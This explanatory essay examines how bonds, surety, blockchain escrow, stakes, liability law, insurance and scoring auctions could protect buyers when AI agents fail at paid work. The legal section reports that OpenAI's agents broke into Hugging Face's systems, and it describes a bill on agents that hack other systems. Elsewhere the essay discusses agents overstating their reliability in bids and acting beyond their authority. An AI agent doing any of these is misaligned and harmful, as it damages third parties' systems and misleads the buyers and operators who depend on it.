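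The formula applies only if the customer takes the bond just when the builder has skimped. If she takes it after any failure, and honest work fails with probability a and skimped work with probability b, the bond must be at least g/(b − a). In the earlier example, the builder could save $20 with cheap sealant, and 20% of honest jobs failed, against 45% of skimped ones, so his bond would have to be $80. An honest builder would lose an average of $16 per job in forfeited bonds and, at 5% interest between jobs, another $4 by tying up the money. He would have to charge $20 extra, the same margin he needed when only his reputation kept him honest. But the bond is a better deal for customers, because forfeited bonds return an average of $16 of that $20 to them.

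### What a bond costs

At an interest rate of 10% a year, tying up a $250 bond for a day costs about 7 cents. Tying it up for two years, so that a cellar can go through two winters, costs $50, which is as much as the builder could save by skimping. Bonds are therefore cheapest where faults appear quickly. An AI agent may finish a job in minutes, but its bond has to stay in place until the buyer has had time to find any faults. An operator with 1,000 such bonds outstanding at once would need $250,000.

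Like minimum asset requirements, bonds exclude able sellers who are poor. A skilled builder without $250 for a bond could borrow the money, but a lender who can't judge his work will charge him as much as it would charge a careless builder.

The buyer may also be tempted to cheat. A homeowner who alone decides whether the job has failed can gain $250 by claiming that a dry cellar leaks. If 4% of customers do this, an honest builder has to add $10 to his price. The bond also deters skimping less, because the builder may lose it however well he works. If skimping raises his chance of losing it only from 4% to 20%, the bond has to be about $313 to deter him, which makes a false complaint even more profitable. Paying the forfeited money to someone other than the buyer would remove her reason to lie and deter the builder just as much, but it would leave her without compensation when the cellar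 does leak.

These objections probably help explain why few employers ask workers to post bonds. Many workers couldn't raise the money, and the rest would have to trust their employer not to invent a reason to keep it. A well-paid worker already has something to lose if the employer catches him shirking, just as Klein and Leffler's builder does.

### Reckless bids from firms near bankruptcy

In construction, a third party called a surety company addresses the shortage of money by guaranteeing to the buyer that the contractor will finish the job. If the contractor defaults, the surety can complete the work itself, find another contractor, or pay the cost of completion, up to the amount of the bond. The United States has required such bonds on larger federal construction projects since the 19th century.

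Calveras, Ganuza and Hauk (2003), in *Wild Bids. Gambling for Resurrection in Procurement Contracts*, explain why buyers need this protection. According to figures they cite from the business data company Dun & Bradstreet, more than 80,000 US contractors went bankrupt between 1990 and 1997, leaving unfinished projects with liabilities of over $21 billion. In their model, all contractors have the same costs but different amounts of wealth, which the buyer can't observe.

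Suppose a project is equally likely to cost $80,000 or $120,000. A contractor that could absorb a $20,000 loss bids the average cost, $100,000. A contractor with only $5,000 can bid $85,000, even if it understands the risk, because it bears little of the possible loss. If the project costs $80,000, it earns $5,000. If the project costs $120,000, it loses its $5,000 and closes, leaving the buyer to pay the rest of the overrun.

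The low bid saves the buyer nothing. Even if she pays only $85,000 when the project is cheap, she pays $115,000 when it is expensive, after collecting the contractor's last $5,000. That averages $100,000, the same as the sound contractor's price, and half the time she also bears the delays and legal costs of a bankruptcy. More bidders make the problem worse. If one contractor in ten is this weak, a weak one will win 27% of auctions with three bidders and 65% of auctions with ten.

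Calveras and colleagues cite a 1996 US auction of radio frequencies as a case where bidders similarly relied on bankruptcy. The winning bids totaled about $10 billion, and the government let the winners pay later without properly checking their credit. Many had bid too much and went bankrupt.

A surety stops reckless bids by charging weak contractors for the losses they would otherwise leave to the buyer. Before issuing a bond, it examines a contractor's accounts, key staff, completed jobs and letters of recommendation. In the model, the surety learns each contractor's wealth exactly and makes no profit on average. The table applies the model's formulas to a bond of $40,000 and an interest rate of 5%.

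| Contractor's wealth | Bid without a bond | Surety's fee | Bid with a bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 or more | $100,000 | $2,000 | $102,000 |
| $5,000 | $85,000 | $17,000 | $102,000 |
| Nothing | $80,000 | $22,000 | $102,000 |

The weak contractors lose their advantage, and the surety finishes the job if one of them wins and runs out of money. A smaller bond would leave the poorest contractors with some advantage, and a larger one would only raise the price. US practice is to require a bond for the full contract price. In this example, that bond would be about $105,000 and would add roughly $3,300 to every bid. Calveras and colleagues argue that a bond's size should depend on how uncertain the costs are, not how high they are. A local road would then need a smaller bond, relative to its cost, than a tunnel under the English Channel.

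Making a contractor pledge its own money can make it more likely to fail. With a letter of credit, a bank promises to pay the buyer but first makes the contractor set aside assets to cover the whole amount, so the bank takes no risk and has no reason to examine the contractor. A contractor with $25,000 could survive a $20,000 overrun, but not after setting aside $10,000 for a letter of credit, which leaves $15,000.

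### What surety bonds achieved

Giuffrida and Rovigatti (2022), in *Supplier Selection and Contract Enforcement*, tested whether surety bonds improve US federal construction projects. They used data from 2005 to 2015 and a change in the contract size at which the government requires a bond. Bonding improved performance on delays by 10.5% and on extra costs by 3.7%. After subtracting the sureties' fees, they estimated savings of about 4% of the federal construction budget, and 16% for mid-size projects.

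They also report suggestive evidence that sureties helped both by selecting better contractors and by monitoring them during the work. Their earlier working paper on service contracts, *Can the Private Sector Ensure the Public Interest?* (2018), describes a threshold that determines when both bonding and extra checks by government offices apply. If that is also true of construction, the later study has to separate the effect of those checks from the effect of the surety. The change in the threshold also mainly affects contracts near it, so the study is weaker evidence about very large projects.

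### A job held in escrow

For AI agents, *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes an Ethereum standard for holding a buyer's payment in escrow. It was published as a draft in February 2026. Each job has a client who pays, a provider who does the work, and an evaluator who decides whether the work is acceptable.

The client creates the job with a description, a deadline and an evaluator. It can name the provider at once or wait for bids. Once the client and provider agree on a price, the client pays it into a program on the blockchain and can't withdraw it before the deadline. The provider submits a reference to the finished work, such as a digital fingerprint of a file. The program pays the provider, minus any fees, if the evaluator approves the work, and refunds the client if the evaluator rejects it.

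The client also gets a full refund if nobody has judged the work by the deadline, even if the provider submitted it on time. A slow evaluator can therefore leave an honest agent unpaid. The evaluator's decision is final, and the standard has no procedure for disputes. Developers can attach extra programs to a job, for example to check that the chosen provider made the winning bid or to refuse providers with poor reputations.

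Escrow guarantees that the money exists, but it is the buyer's money. The provider puts up nothing, so the most it can lose by failing is its pay and the cost of the attempt. With a stake, the provider pledges its own money as well. If the price is P, an agent that skimps and gets caught loses P from escrow plus its stake S, so the stake needed to deter it is

S ≥ g/q − P.

With the earlier figures and a price of $100, escrow covers $100 of the required $250 and the agent has to stake the other $150. Escrow alone is enough if the price is at least $250. Gatta and colleagues show that the stake may have to be larger if an agent can abandon its name after cheating.

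A stake can also make bids reflect how often an agent fails. In the previous section, the buyer could choose on price alone when sellers owed the full $60 value of a failed job. Escrow and a stake that total $60 have the same effect. Seller A, bidding $16, would stake $44, and an informed seller B, bidding $29, would stake $31. With escrow alone, sellers are in effect paid only on success, so B would win.

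### Who judges the evaluator

ERC-8183 lets the client act as the evaluator, so a dishonest client can reject good work, get its money back and use the work anyway. This is the same problem as the homeowner's false complaint, except that the client gains only the price because there is no stake to seize.

An outside evaluator may favor the provider, because the proposal's sample code can pay the evaluator a percentage of the price, but only when it approves the work. At 2%, the evaluator would get $2 for approving a $100 job and nothing for rejecting it. In the online discussion of *ERC-8183*, developers describe a test version of an evaluation service that charges a fixed fee for each evaluation. This removes the bias if the evaluator also receives the fee for rejections.

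Evaluators could post stakes too. Another contribution to the discussion of *ERC-8183* describes evaluators who must pledge a minimum amount and wait before receiving work. The system assigns them to jobs partly at random, so that clients can't choose a friendly one, and takes money from those who perform badly. The contributor notes that this loss has to exceed the gain from corruption. By the bond formula, it has to be several times larger if corruption usually goes unnoticed. An evaluator who could collect a $1,000 bribe with a one-in-five chance of being caught would have to stake $5,000. Somebody also has to decide whether the evaluator was corrupt, and that person needs a reason to be honest too.

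Several judges are harder to bribe than one. A proposed Ethereum standard would have a council of agents post bonds and submit their answers in encoded form before revealing them, so that they can't copy one another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) mentions a related method that rewards judges who agree with the majority. That method works badly if most judges run on similar models and make the same errors, because a judge who notices a mistake would lose money for reporting it.

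Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a way to avoid judging every job. The agent posts a stake before it starts, and the system treats the work as successful unless the buyer challenges it within a set period. To challenge it, the buyer must post a bond equal to the agent's stake. If an automatic check can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides whether the agent gets its stake back or loses it. Faults that appear after the period ends still lower the agent's reputation.

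The matching bond discourages false complaints, but it may discourage valid ones too. Suppose the price is $100, each side has pledged $150, and the winner of a dispute takes the loser's pledge. A buyer who challenges gains $250 if she wins, including the refund, and loses $150 if she doesn't. On average, she gains by challenging only if her chance of winning is above 37.5%. A buyer who can't judge code well may let faulty work pass, and one without a spare $150 can't challenge at all.

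Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that an agent that abandons a job could pay the difference if its replacement costs more. An agent that won the job at $8 would owe $8 if the next one charged $16. This measures the buyer's loss without asking what the job was worth to her, although it ignores the delay. The penalty is largest for agents that bid far below their rivals, and many of these low bidders underestimated the job. Tomašev and colleagues have not tested any of these arrangements.

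### Early marketplaces

The cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened a test version of a marketplace for AI agents in June 2026. According to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026), it was to use escrow for complex work and immediate payment for standard services. The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact* reports that a partner, GenLayer, was supplying the technology to resolve disputes. But *OKX Bets on AI Agents Being Crypto's Next Customers* reports that escrow and dispute resolution were both still to come, and that early business was mainly small, repeated purchases such as security checks and market data.

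OKX says its payment system will become a version of ERC-8183. None of these accounts gives the number of disputes, how often buyers won them or what they cost to settle. Cheap data requests would provide little evidence about this, because a buyer who loses a few cents has no reason to start a dispute. Useful evidence would have to come from larger jobs whose quality buyers and sellers can reasonably disagree about.

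### When an agent does not know that it will fail

The bond formula assumes that a seller gains something by working badly. An agent that does its best and fails has no such gain, so no bond, however large, can make it succeed, though forfeiting the bond can bankrupt it sooner.

The overconfident version of seller B fails 40% of the time but expects to fail only 5% of the time. If escrow and stake together must total $60, it would lose an average of $21 per job, and an operator with $1,000 would run out of money after about 48 jobs, about 19 of them failures. With escrow alone, the same money would last for more than 500 jobs, with over 200 failures. The stake therefore spares buyers most of the failures and compensates them for the rest, but it ruins an operator that may have acted in good faith.

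A stake resembles a letter of credit in that nobody has to examine the agent before accepting its money, whereas a surety would examine the agent first. Suppose every seller needs a guarantor that will pay the buyer $60 if the job fails. A guarantor that has seen enough of B's past jobs knows that B fails 40% of the time and charges $24 or more, whatever B believes about itself. B then has to bid at least $29 to cover its costs and the fee. Seller A pays $6 for its guarantee, bids $16 and wins. An able seller that underrates itself also benefits. If A thought it succeeded only 75% of the time, it would bid $25 when pledging its own money, but with a guarantor it would still bid $16.

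The guarantor thus supplies the estimate that the agent lacks, and it loses money if that estimate is wrong. It needs enough results to make the estimate, but a 40% failure rate is easy to tell from the 5% that B claims. In 20 jobs, the guarantor would expect eight failures instead of one. A harder problem is that copies of an agent fail together. If the guarantor covered 1,000 copies of A for $6 each, it would collect $6,000 but owe $60,000 if they all failed at once.

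## Who pays when an AI agent fails: operators and insurers

If nobody has arranged for a guarantor, the buyer of a failed job has to recover the loss from whoever is legally responsible, and that cannot be the AI agent. The US law firm Dickinson Wright notes in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) that an agent owns nothing and cannot be sued, fined or jailed. The loss must therefore fall on the developer that built the underlying model, the operator that runs the agent, the buyer who uses its work, or an insurer that has agreed to pay for one of them.

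### Who can prevent the failure most cheaply

One principle is to place each loss on whoever can prevent it at the lowest cost, a party lawyers call the cheapest cost avoider. A developer can train the model to make fewer mistakes. An operator can restrict what the agent may do and add checks. A buyer can give clear instructions and inspect the result.

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers once a month. In 2% of months it sends $5,000 to the wrong account and the money can't be recovered, so the expected loss is $100 a month. The developer could halve the failure rate by spending $1 million to retrain the model.

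| Precaution | Cost per job | Share of failures prevented | Remaining expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0% | $100 | $100 |
| Operator confirms new account numbers | $15 | 80% | $20 | $35 |
| Buyer checks every payment | $60 | 95% | $5 | $65 |
| Developer retrains, model does 10,000 such jobs | $100 | 50% | $50 | $150 |
| Developer retrains, model does 1 million such jobs | $1 | 50% | $50 | $51 |

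The operator is the cheapest cost avoider. If it has to pay for failures, it will spend $15 to avoid $80 of losses. If the buyer has to bear the losses, she will check every payment herself, which raises the two parties' combined cost by $30 per job. She could instead pay the operator to confirm the account numbers, but only if she knows how often the agent fails and how much the check would help.

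Making the operator liable doesn't always lead to worthwhile fixes. Even after the operator starts confirming account numbers, retraining the model would prevent another $10 of losses per job. Retraining costs $1 million, so it is worthwhile if the model does more than 100,000 such jobs. No single operator would pay that much, so the developer needs its own incentive, such as a share of the liability or the prospect of losing customers.

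Agency law has long dealt with how to control a person who acts on someone else's behalf. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies it to AI agents, along with the economics of delegation. Both help identify what can go wrong. An agent may have information that its user lacks, it has discretion over how to do the job, and it may not serve the user's interests. In one example, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify which methods the agent may use, when it must ask for permission, or whether it may pass tasks to other agents.

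Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual remedies for such problems, might not work on AI agents, because people cannot interpret the agents' decisions and the agents act at unprecedented speed and scale. Unlike a human representative, an AI agent has no pay, job or savings to lose, so a financial penalty can improve its work only if the operator changes something in response. An operator that approved every step would also lose much of what it saved by using an agent. Confirming account numbers takes little effort because new accounts are rare and easy to spot, but a long coding job may contain no such obvious point to check.

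### The law in December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects even if the manufacturer was not careless. But only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. The directive excludes property used only for business, data used for professional purposes, and pure economic loss, meaning a loss of money without injury or property damage.

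A company whose agent sends $5,000 to the wrong account therefore gets nothing under this directive, and most failed paid work resembles this case. A family might have a claim, however, if a defective agent that controls their heating causes a house fire.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove fault in some other claims, but withdrew it in 2025. A European buyer with a purely financial loss therefore still depends mainly on the contract and on national liability law.

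The United States has no federal law on liability for AI agents, but many existing rules apply, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as a legal representative. Nearly every state has adopted a law under which software can make a binding contract without human review. An operator whose agent bids too little for a job probably can't escape the contract just because no person approved the price.

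On 1 October 2026, Senators Hawley and Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that could expose both developers and operators to civil and criminal liability when their agents hack into other systems. OpenAI had by then acknowledged that its agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Existing hacking laws generally require intent or knowledge, which is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing. If passed, the bill would address that gap. As Dickinson Wright describes it, the bill concerns break-ins, not poor work for a paying customer.

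One of the largest AI developers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. This makes sense for failures that the operator can prevent most easily, such as giving an agent access to the wrong bank account. But it also removes one of the developer's reasons to fix faults in the model itself. An operator can try to pass the same responsibility on to its own customers, who may be least able to prevent the failure. By contrast, *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) notes that Microsoft and others have promised to cover certain claims against customers who use their generative AI.

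A contract can't normally remove the rights of people who never agreed to it. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI under a California law against unauthorized computer access. The nonprofit argues that the company can't avoid responsibility by claiming that "an AI did it". OpenAI is contesting the suit.

### The Air Canada ruling

A small Canadian case shows how a court can deal with a purely financial loss. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but it linked to a page stating that the airline didn't give the discount after travel. Air Canada refused his claim, and he took it to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

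Air Canada argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate entity, responsible for its own answers. The tribunal rejected this in 2024 and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650, plus interest and fees.

The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. The principle of the cheapest cost avoider also places the responsibility on Air Canada, because it could correct the chatbot once for everybody, whereas every customer would have to verify every reply.

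Dickinson Wright expects US courts to reach similar conclusions. But a small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind them, and Moffatt's claim concerned a specific false statement. A buyer whose agent wrote poor code would have to show what the operator had promised or which precaution it had failed to take. The tribunal also didn't decide what a chatbot's supplier might owe the airline.

### How an insurer can make an operator careful

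An operator may not have enough money to pay a buyer who has a good claim. Insurance can solve this problem, but it can also make the operator less careful. If an insurer covers every misdirected payment for a fixed premium, the operator in the example gains nothing by spending $15 to confirm account numbers.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm despite this problem. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, though he states that it did not fund the research. The insurer's tools he lists include deductibles, premiums based on each customer's risk, monitoring, and conditions customers must meet to keep their cover.

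A deductible is the part of each loss that the insured party pays. Confirming account numbers lowers the operator's chance of failure from 2% to 0.4%, so a deductible of $937.50 or more gives the operator a reason to confirm them. Like damages, a deductible has little effect on an operator that is overconfident about its agent. An operator that believes the failure rate is 0.2% would pay for the check only if the deductible were at least $9,375, which is more than the entire loss.

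A premium based on the actual risk can influence even this overconfident operator. An insurer that has tested the agent can charge $100 per job without the check and $20 with it, before adding its own costs. An insured operator then saves $65 per job by adding the check, after paying for the check itself, whatever it believes about its agent. But the operator expects to lose only $10 per job without the check, so it will think both premiums too high and prefer to go uninsured. Buyers or the market would therefore have to require insurance.

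Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report led by AIUC, propose a formula for such premiums:

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation / (1 − profit margin).

Severity is the cost of a failure, probability is how often the agent fails, and exposure is how much the operator uses it. The next two factors adjust for the system's safeguards and for the kind of business it serves. The last allows for accumulation, meaning failures that hit many customers at once. If the operator does 1,000 jobs a year with the check, its expected loss is $20,000. With factors of, say, 0.9 for good safeguards, 1.25 for handling money and 1.2 for accumulation, and a profit margin of 10% of the premium, the premium is $30,000, or $30 per job. The insurer should not count a safeguard twice, because tests of the complete agent already reflect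 its benefit.

Trout and colleagues suggest estimating the probability of failure from tests that imitate the agent's real work, and estimating severity by having testers try to make the agent do as much damage as possible. The first kind of test is good at detecting frequent failures but provides only weak evidence about rare ones. If 3,000 representative tests produced no failures, we could be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. At that rate, an agent that does a million jobs could still fail up to about 1,000 times. Deliberate attacks can show what a serious failure would look like, but not how often one will happen.

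An agent can change after it passes its tests, so Trout and colleagues recommend repeating them, for example every quarter. They also want model providers to give insurers data on which model version an operator uses, which tools its agents call and how often safety filters block them. An insurer could then see a much longer record than any single buyer can, although operators may not want to disclose so much about their business.

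Other kinds of insurance already reward precautions. According to Trout and colleagues, inspections have changed nuclear operators' premiums by up to about 40%, and cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security. It is less clear how much such measures reduce losses. In a survey of German businesses, cyber losses grew by about 70% over four years among insured firms, compared with almost 250% across the economy, but firms that buy insurance may already have been more careful. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt cyber insurers have reduced harm by improving security.

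### What insurers cover now

An operator without a special AI policy may still have some cover, because many ordinary policies for professional mistakes, cyberattacks or general liability neither explicitly include nor explicitly exclude losses caused by AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) calls this "silent AI" exposure and warns that policyholders may discover gaps only when they make a claim. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in such policies.

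AIUC has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells specialist cover. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports complaints from within the industry that the warnings are overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. A Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, attributes a similar figure to the insurance broker Aon, but several Aon employees coauthored AIUC's report, so this may not be independent confirmation. The figure also describes where the exposure is, not how many claims insurers will refuse.

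Insurers have begun to remove this accidental cover. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, whose standard forms many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Its owner, Verisk, is considering another for AI agents. Trout and colleagues report that US regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusion forms insurers have filed. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may also narrow their cover through new definitions or application questions, which policyholders can easily overlook. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, objects that exclusions will increase disputes and says it will advise clients to look for cover elsewhere.

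A few insurers instead explicitly cover AI failures. Munich Re insures against errors by AI models for up to $50 million. Armilla tests models before it insures them and, according to Newsmax, declines to cover anything related to medical diagnosis or mental health. Cowbell plans to offer a policy for small and medium-sized US businesses from 1 January 2027. National Law Review reports that the policy would apply when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or produces inaccurate output, and could cover misdirected transactions and runaway usage charges. The operator in the example might be able to claim for its $5,000 mistakes.

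Public descriptions of such policies can overstate what the contracts cover. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They relied mainly on insurers' public statements and treat the result as an upper limit on the explicit cover available. They did not measure whether insurers paid claims.

Munich Re's older product, aiSure, comes closest to a guarantee of good work. Since 2018 it has insured against model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate because real data have changed since it was trained. Trout and colleagues expect such performance guarantees to become a smaller part of the market. Most of the newer policies are better suited to occasional large losses. An operator with a $937.50 deductible would still pay for nearly every failure on $60 jobs itself, so escrow or a stake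 would better protect the buyers of those jobs.

Even $50 million of cover is small for the largest companies. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the major developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. EconoFact reports that some developers have considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims themselves. Trout and colleagues believe insurers could offer billions in cover by 2030, but only if the industry shares data and agrees on standards.

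### Why agents are hard to insure

Insurers normally set prices from years of past claims, but a claim from last year may involve a model that nobody uses any more. Testing is attractive because it measures the current agent. But insurers will need claims to find out whether the tests predict real losses, and agents may change again before enough claims arrive.

A more serious difficulty is that copies of one model can all fail together. Insurance works best when a few customers have losses while the rest pay premiums. Trout and colleagues report that three developers account for over 80% of the market for models supplied to businesses. Leung and colleagues consider this concentration the clearest new problem that AI poses for insurers. They cite Kevin Kalinich of Aon, who argues that an insurer can absorb a very large loss at one company but can't easily price a developer's mistake that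 affects many customers.

For now, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by the underlying model, including its hallucinations (false statements or other made-up output). This protects the insurer but would leave operators without cover for some of the most common ways an agent's work fails.

The exclusion would also be hard to apply. Suppose an agent invents an account number and sends money to it. The insurer would have to determine whether the model caused the error or the operator gave it bad data or unclear instructions. Trout and colleagues suggest giving the same request to the model without the operator's tools. But agents often fail at a task in one run and succeed in another, so a correct answer the second time wouldn't rule out a model error.

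Trout expects insurance to reduce harm most in catastrophes that affect people other than customers. He sees much less potential for it to reduce small losses and product faults, because customers already punish sellers for those. Overconfident operators could be an exception, since Trout includes overconfidence among the errors that insurers can correct. For many ordinary jobs, however, insurance may do more to compensate buyers than to prevent failures.

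### Giving agents legal personality

Some proposals would let an AI agent pay for its own failures by giving it legal personality similar to a company's, which allows the company to own property, sign contracts and be sued. Kolt traces the idea to Lawrence Solum's 1992 article *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause.

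If an agent had its own assets, buyers could see how much money was available to compensate them and would know whom to sue, even if the agent's operator were anonymous or had gone out of business. The agent could also keep part of its earnings as a reserve, so a successful agent could pay for larger failures.

But the operator would decide how much money each agent starts with, and it would have reason to choose very little. Suppose an operator with $100,000 runs 100 agents, and one of them causes a $5,000 loss. If the operator is liable, the buyer recovers everything. If each agent is a separate legal person with $1,000, the buyer recovers only $1,000 and the operator keeps the other $99,000. A law could require larger reserves or make the operator cover the shortfall, but an operator that must always cover the shortfall is liable much as it would be if its agents were not separate legal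 persons.

Owning money also wouldn't by itself make an agent careful. A person tries to avoid paying damages because he wants to keep his savings, but an agent would have to be built to take its balance into account and to judge its own risk of failure correctly. A court would have to decide whether two copies of an agent share one debt, and whether an agent still owes it after its operator replaces the model. A stake pledged by the operator gives buyers the same reserve they can see, avoids these questions, and leaves the operator responsible for any loss beyond the stake.

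## Auctions that combine bids, records and penalties

A buyer who can see sellers' records and make them pay for failures still has to decide which offer to accept. In a scoring auction, she announces a formula that combines price and quality, and the bidder with the best score gets the job. The Italian utility that counted past performance for 25% of a bidder's score ran such an auction. The economist Yeon-Koo Che studied scoring auctions formally in 1993, and *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to AI agents.

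### Why sellers exaggerate when the score depends on their claims

Consider again the job worth $60 to the buyer. Seller A spends $10 on an attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, while seller B spends $5 and succeeds 60% of the time. If the buyer pays a price b only for success, a natural score is her expected gain,

score = p × (60 − b).

At their break-even prices of $11.11 and $8.33, A scores 44 and B scores 31. A wins despite its higher price, as it should.

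This works only if the buyer knows p. Suppose she relies on the bidders' own figures, and B claims a 100% chance of success at a price of $15. B then scores 45 and beats A. B expects a profit of $4, while the buyer gains $27 on average instead of the $45 she was promised. A can claim 100% too, and once every bidder does, the score is 60 − b and the lowest price wins again.

A buyer can see whether work arrived by the promised date and refuse to pay if it didn't, but one failed job can't disprove a claimed 90% chance of success. MarketBench's live test included a penalty for failure in its score, but it multiplied the penalty by the bidder's own claimed chance of failing, so bidders could still improve their scores by overstating their chance of success.

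### Paying for what the seller delivers

Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2008), in *Fault tolerant mechanism design*, found a payment rule under which sellers do best by reporting honestly. Each seller states its cost c and its chance of success p. The buyer calculates the surplus each seller claims it would create, which is 60p − c in this example, and gives the job to the seller with the highest. That seller receives the full $60 only if it succeeds, and pays the buyer the runner-up's claimed surplus whether or not it succeeds.

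Under Porter and colleagues' rule, a seller's claim affects whether it wins but not what it pays or receives afterwards. The obvious extension of a second-price auction would instead credit the winner with the value it said it would create, which would reward a seller for claiming 100%.

| | Both sellers report the truth | B claims 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | A | B |
| Winner's claimed surplus | $44 | $52 |
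| Runner-up's claimed surplus | $31 | $44 |
| Winner receives on success | $29 | $16 |
| Winner pays on failure | $31 | $44 |
| Winner's true expected profit | $13 | −$13 |
| Buyer's gain, whatever happens | $31 | $44 |

The winner in effect buys the job at a price set by its rival and keeps whatever the job turns out to be worth. Only the seller that creates the most surplus profits from this, so B has no reason to lie in order to win. A would receive and pay the same amounts if the buyer paid it the next-lowest bid in advance and A owed full damages.

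The rule deters lies, but it doesn't help a B that sincerely believes it succeeds 95% of the time. That B expects to earn $8, wins the auction, and loses $13 on average, just as the liar would.

The rule also needs sellers that can pay when they fail. If B had only $10, it would earn 60 cents on average by claiming 95%, and lying would be worthwhile again. Close competition increases the amount a seller must be able to pay. If A's rival could create a surplus of $43, A would receive only $17 for a success and pay $43 for a failure. A bond can guarantee the payment, but Porter and colleagues acknowledge that such fines may be undesirable and that they don't know how to limit sellers' risk in this setting. They also assume that sellers care only about average profit. In the honest case, A loses $41 on one job in ten, including its own costs, and a cautious operator might refuse those terms.

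### Jobs that depend on one another

Porter and colleagues want a rule under which telling the truth is each seller's best choice whatever the others say, neither an honest seller nor the buyer expects a loss, and the work goes where it creates the most surplus. A generalized version achieves all of this for any number of separate jobs whose total value is the sum of their individual values.

No rule can achieve all four goals when the value of one job depends on another. Suppose a homeowner needs her cellar both drained and waterproofed, and the two jobs are worth $3,000 together but nothing separately. Only one builder can do the draining and only one other can do the waterproofing, and neither has any costs. If either builder were missing, she would get nothing, so the rule credits each of them with the full $3,000. She therefore pays $6,000 for work worth $3,000. A rule can still achieve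 the other three goals if someone covers her loss.

A different difficulty arises when one seller can start only after another has finished, because its earnings depend on whether the first seller told the truth about its own reliability. Porter and colleagues prove that no rule can then achieve all four goals, even if the buyer values each task independently. If the value of one task also depends on whether others are completed, dropping the buyer's protection still doesn't make the other three goals achievable together. In that case, Porter and colleagues can guarantee only that honesty is a seller's best choice if the other sellers are honest. Many software projects have both features, since one agent may have to write code before another can test it, and neither part is worth much alone.

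More is possible if the buyer can check what the work actually cost. She can then reimburse each seller's costs and give every bidder a small share of the resulting surplus or loss. With a share of 5%, A would get back its $10 either way, plus $2.50 after a success or minus 50 cents after a failure. B would get the same bonus or deduction even though it did no work, so it would want the better seller to win. Porter and colleagues show that this method achieves all four goals, even for jobs that depend on one another, provided that the other sellers are honest. A detailed log of an AI agent's token use might let the buyer check its costs.

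But the method moves the cost of an honest mistake from the seller to the buyer. If B wins after wrongly estimating that it succeeds 95% of the time, it still earns $1.55 on average. The buyer keeps about $28, compared with almost $40 if A had done the work. B also has no losses that might make it question its estimate.

### Putting a record in place of the claim

To correct honest mistakes, the buyer needs an estimate that doesn't come from the seller. In *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation*, Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues (2009) criticize Porter and colleagues for assuming that sellers can accurately measure their own chances of success. A buyer and a seller may also disagree about whether a job succeeded, so even an honest report can mislead the buyer. Ramchurn and colleagues propose that the buyer combine her own experience of a seller with reports from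 others. If she has hired it ten times, for example, she can also learn from someone who has hired it fifty times.

Suppose the records show that B succeeds 60% of the time. The buyer now credits B with a surplus of $31, whatever B believes, so A wins and B avoids an average loss of $13. An overconfident B could try to undo the correction by understating its cost, but here even a claimed cost of zero would raise its surplus only to $36, which is too low to win. If B's recorded success rate were 75%, though, claiming a cost of zero would raise its surplus from $40 to $45 and win it the job. The buyer can prevent this if she knows the cost, for example because an agent's model has a public price per token and she can see how many tokens it usually needs.

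Bidders who report on each other have a new way to gain by lying. A pays the runner-up's surplus, so it gains if B looks worse. If A's reports lowered B's estimated chance of success from 60% to 30%, B's surplus would fall to $13 and A would earn $18 more. The market can remove this gain by ignoring A's reports when it calculates what A pays.

Ramchurn and colleagues prove that honest reporting can be in everyone's interest in their mechanism. Their proof requires that payments depend on whether jobs succeed, and that nobody benefits directly when another seller gets a job. A reviewer who secretly owns one of the sellers would violate the second condition. A market depends less on reviewers' honesty if it records outcomes itself, for instance when it releases money from escrow.

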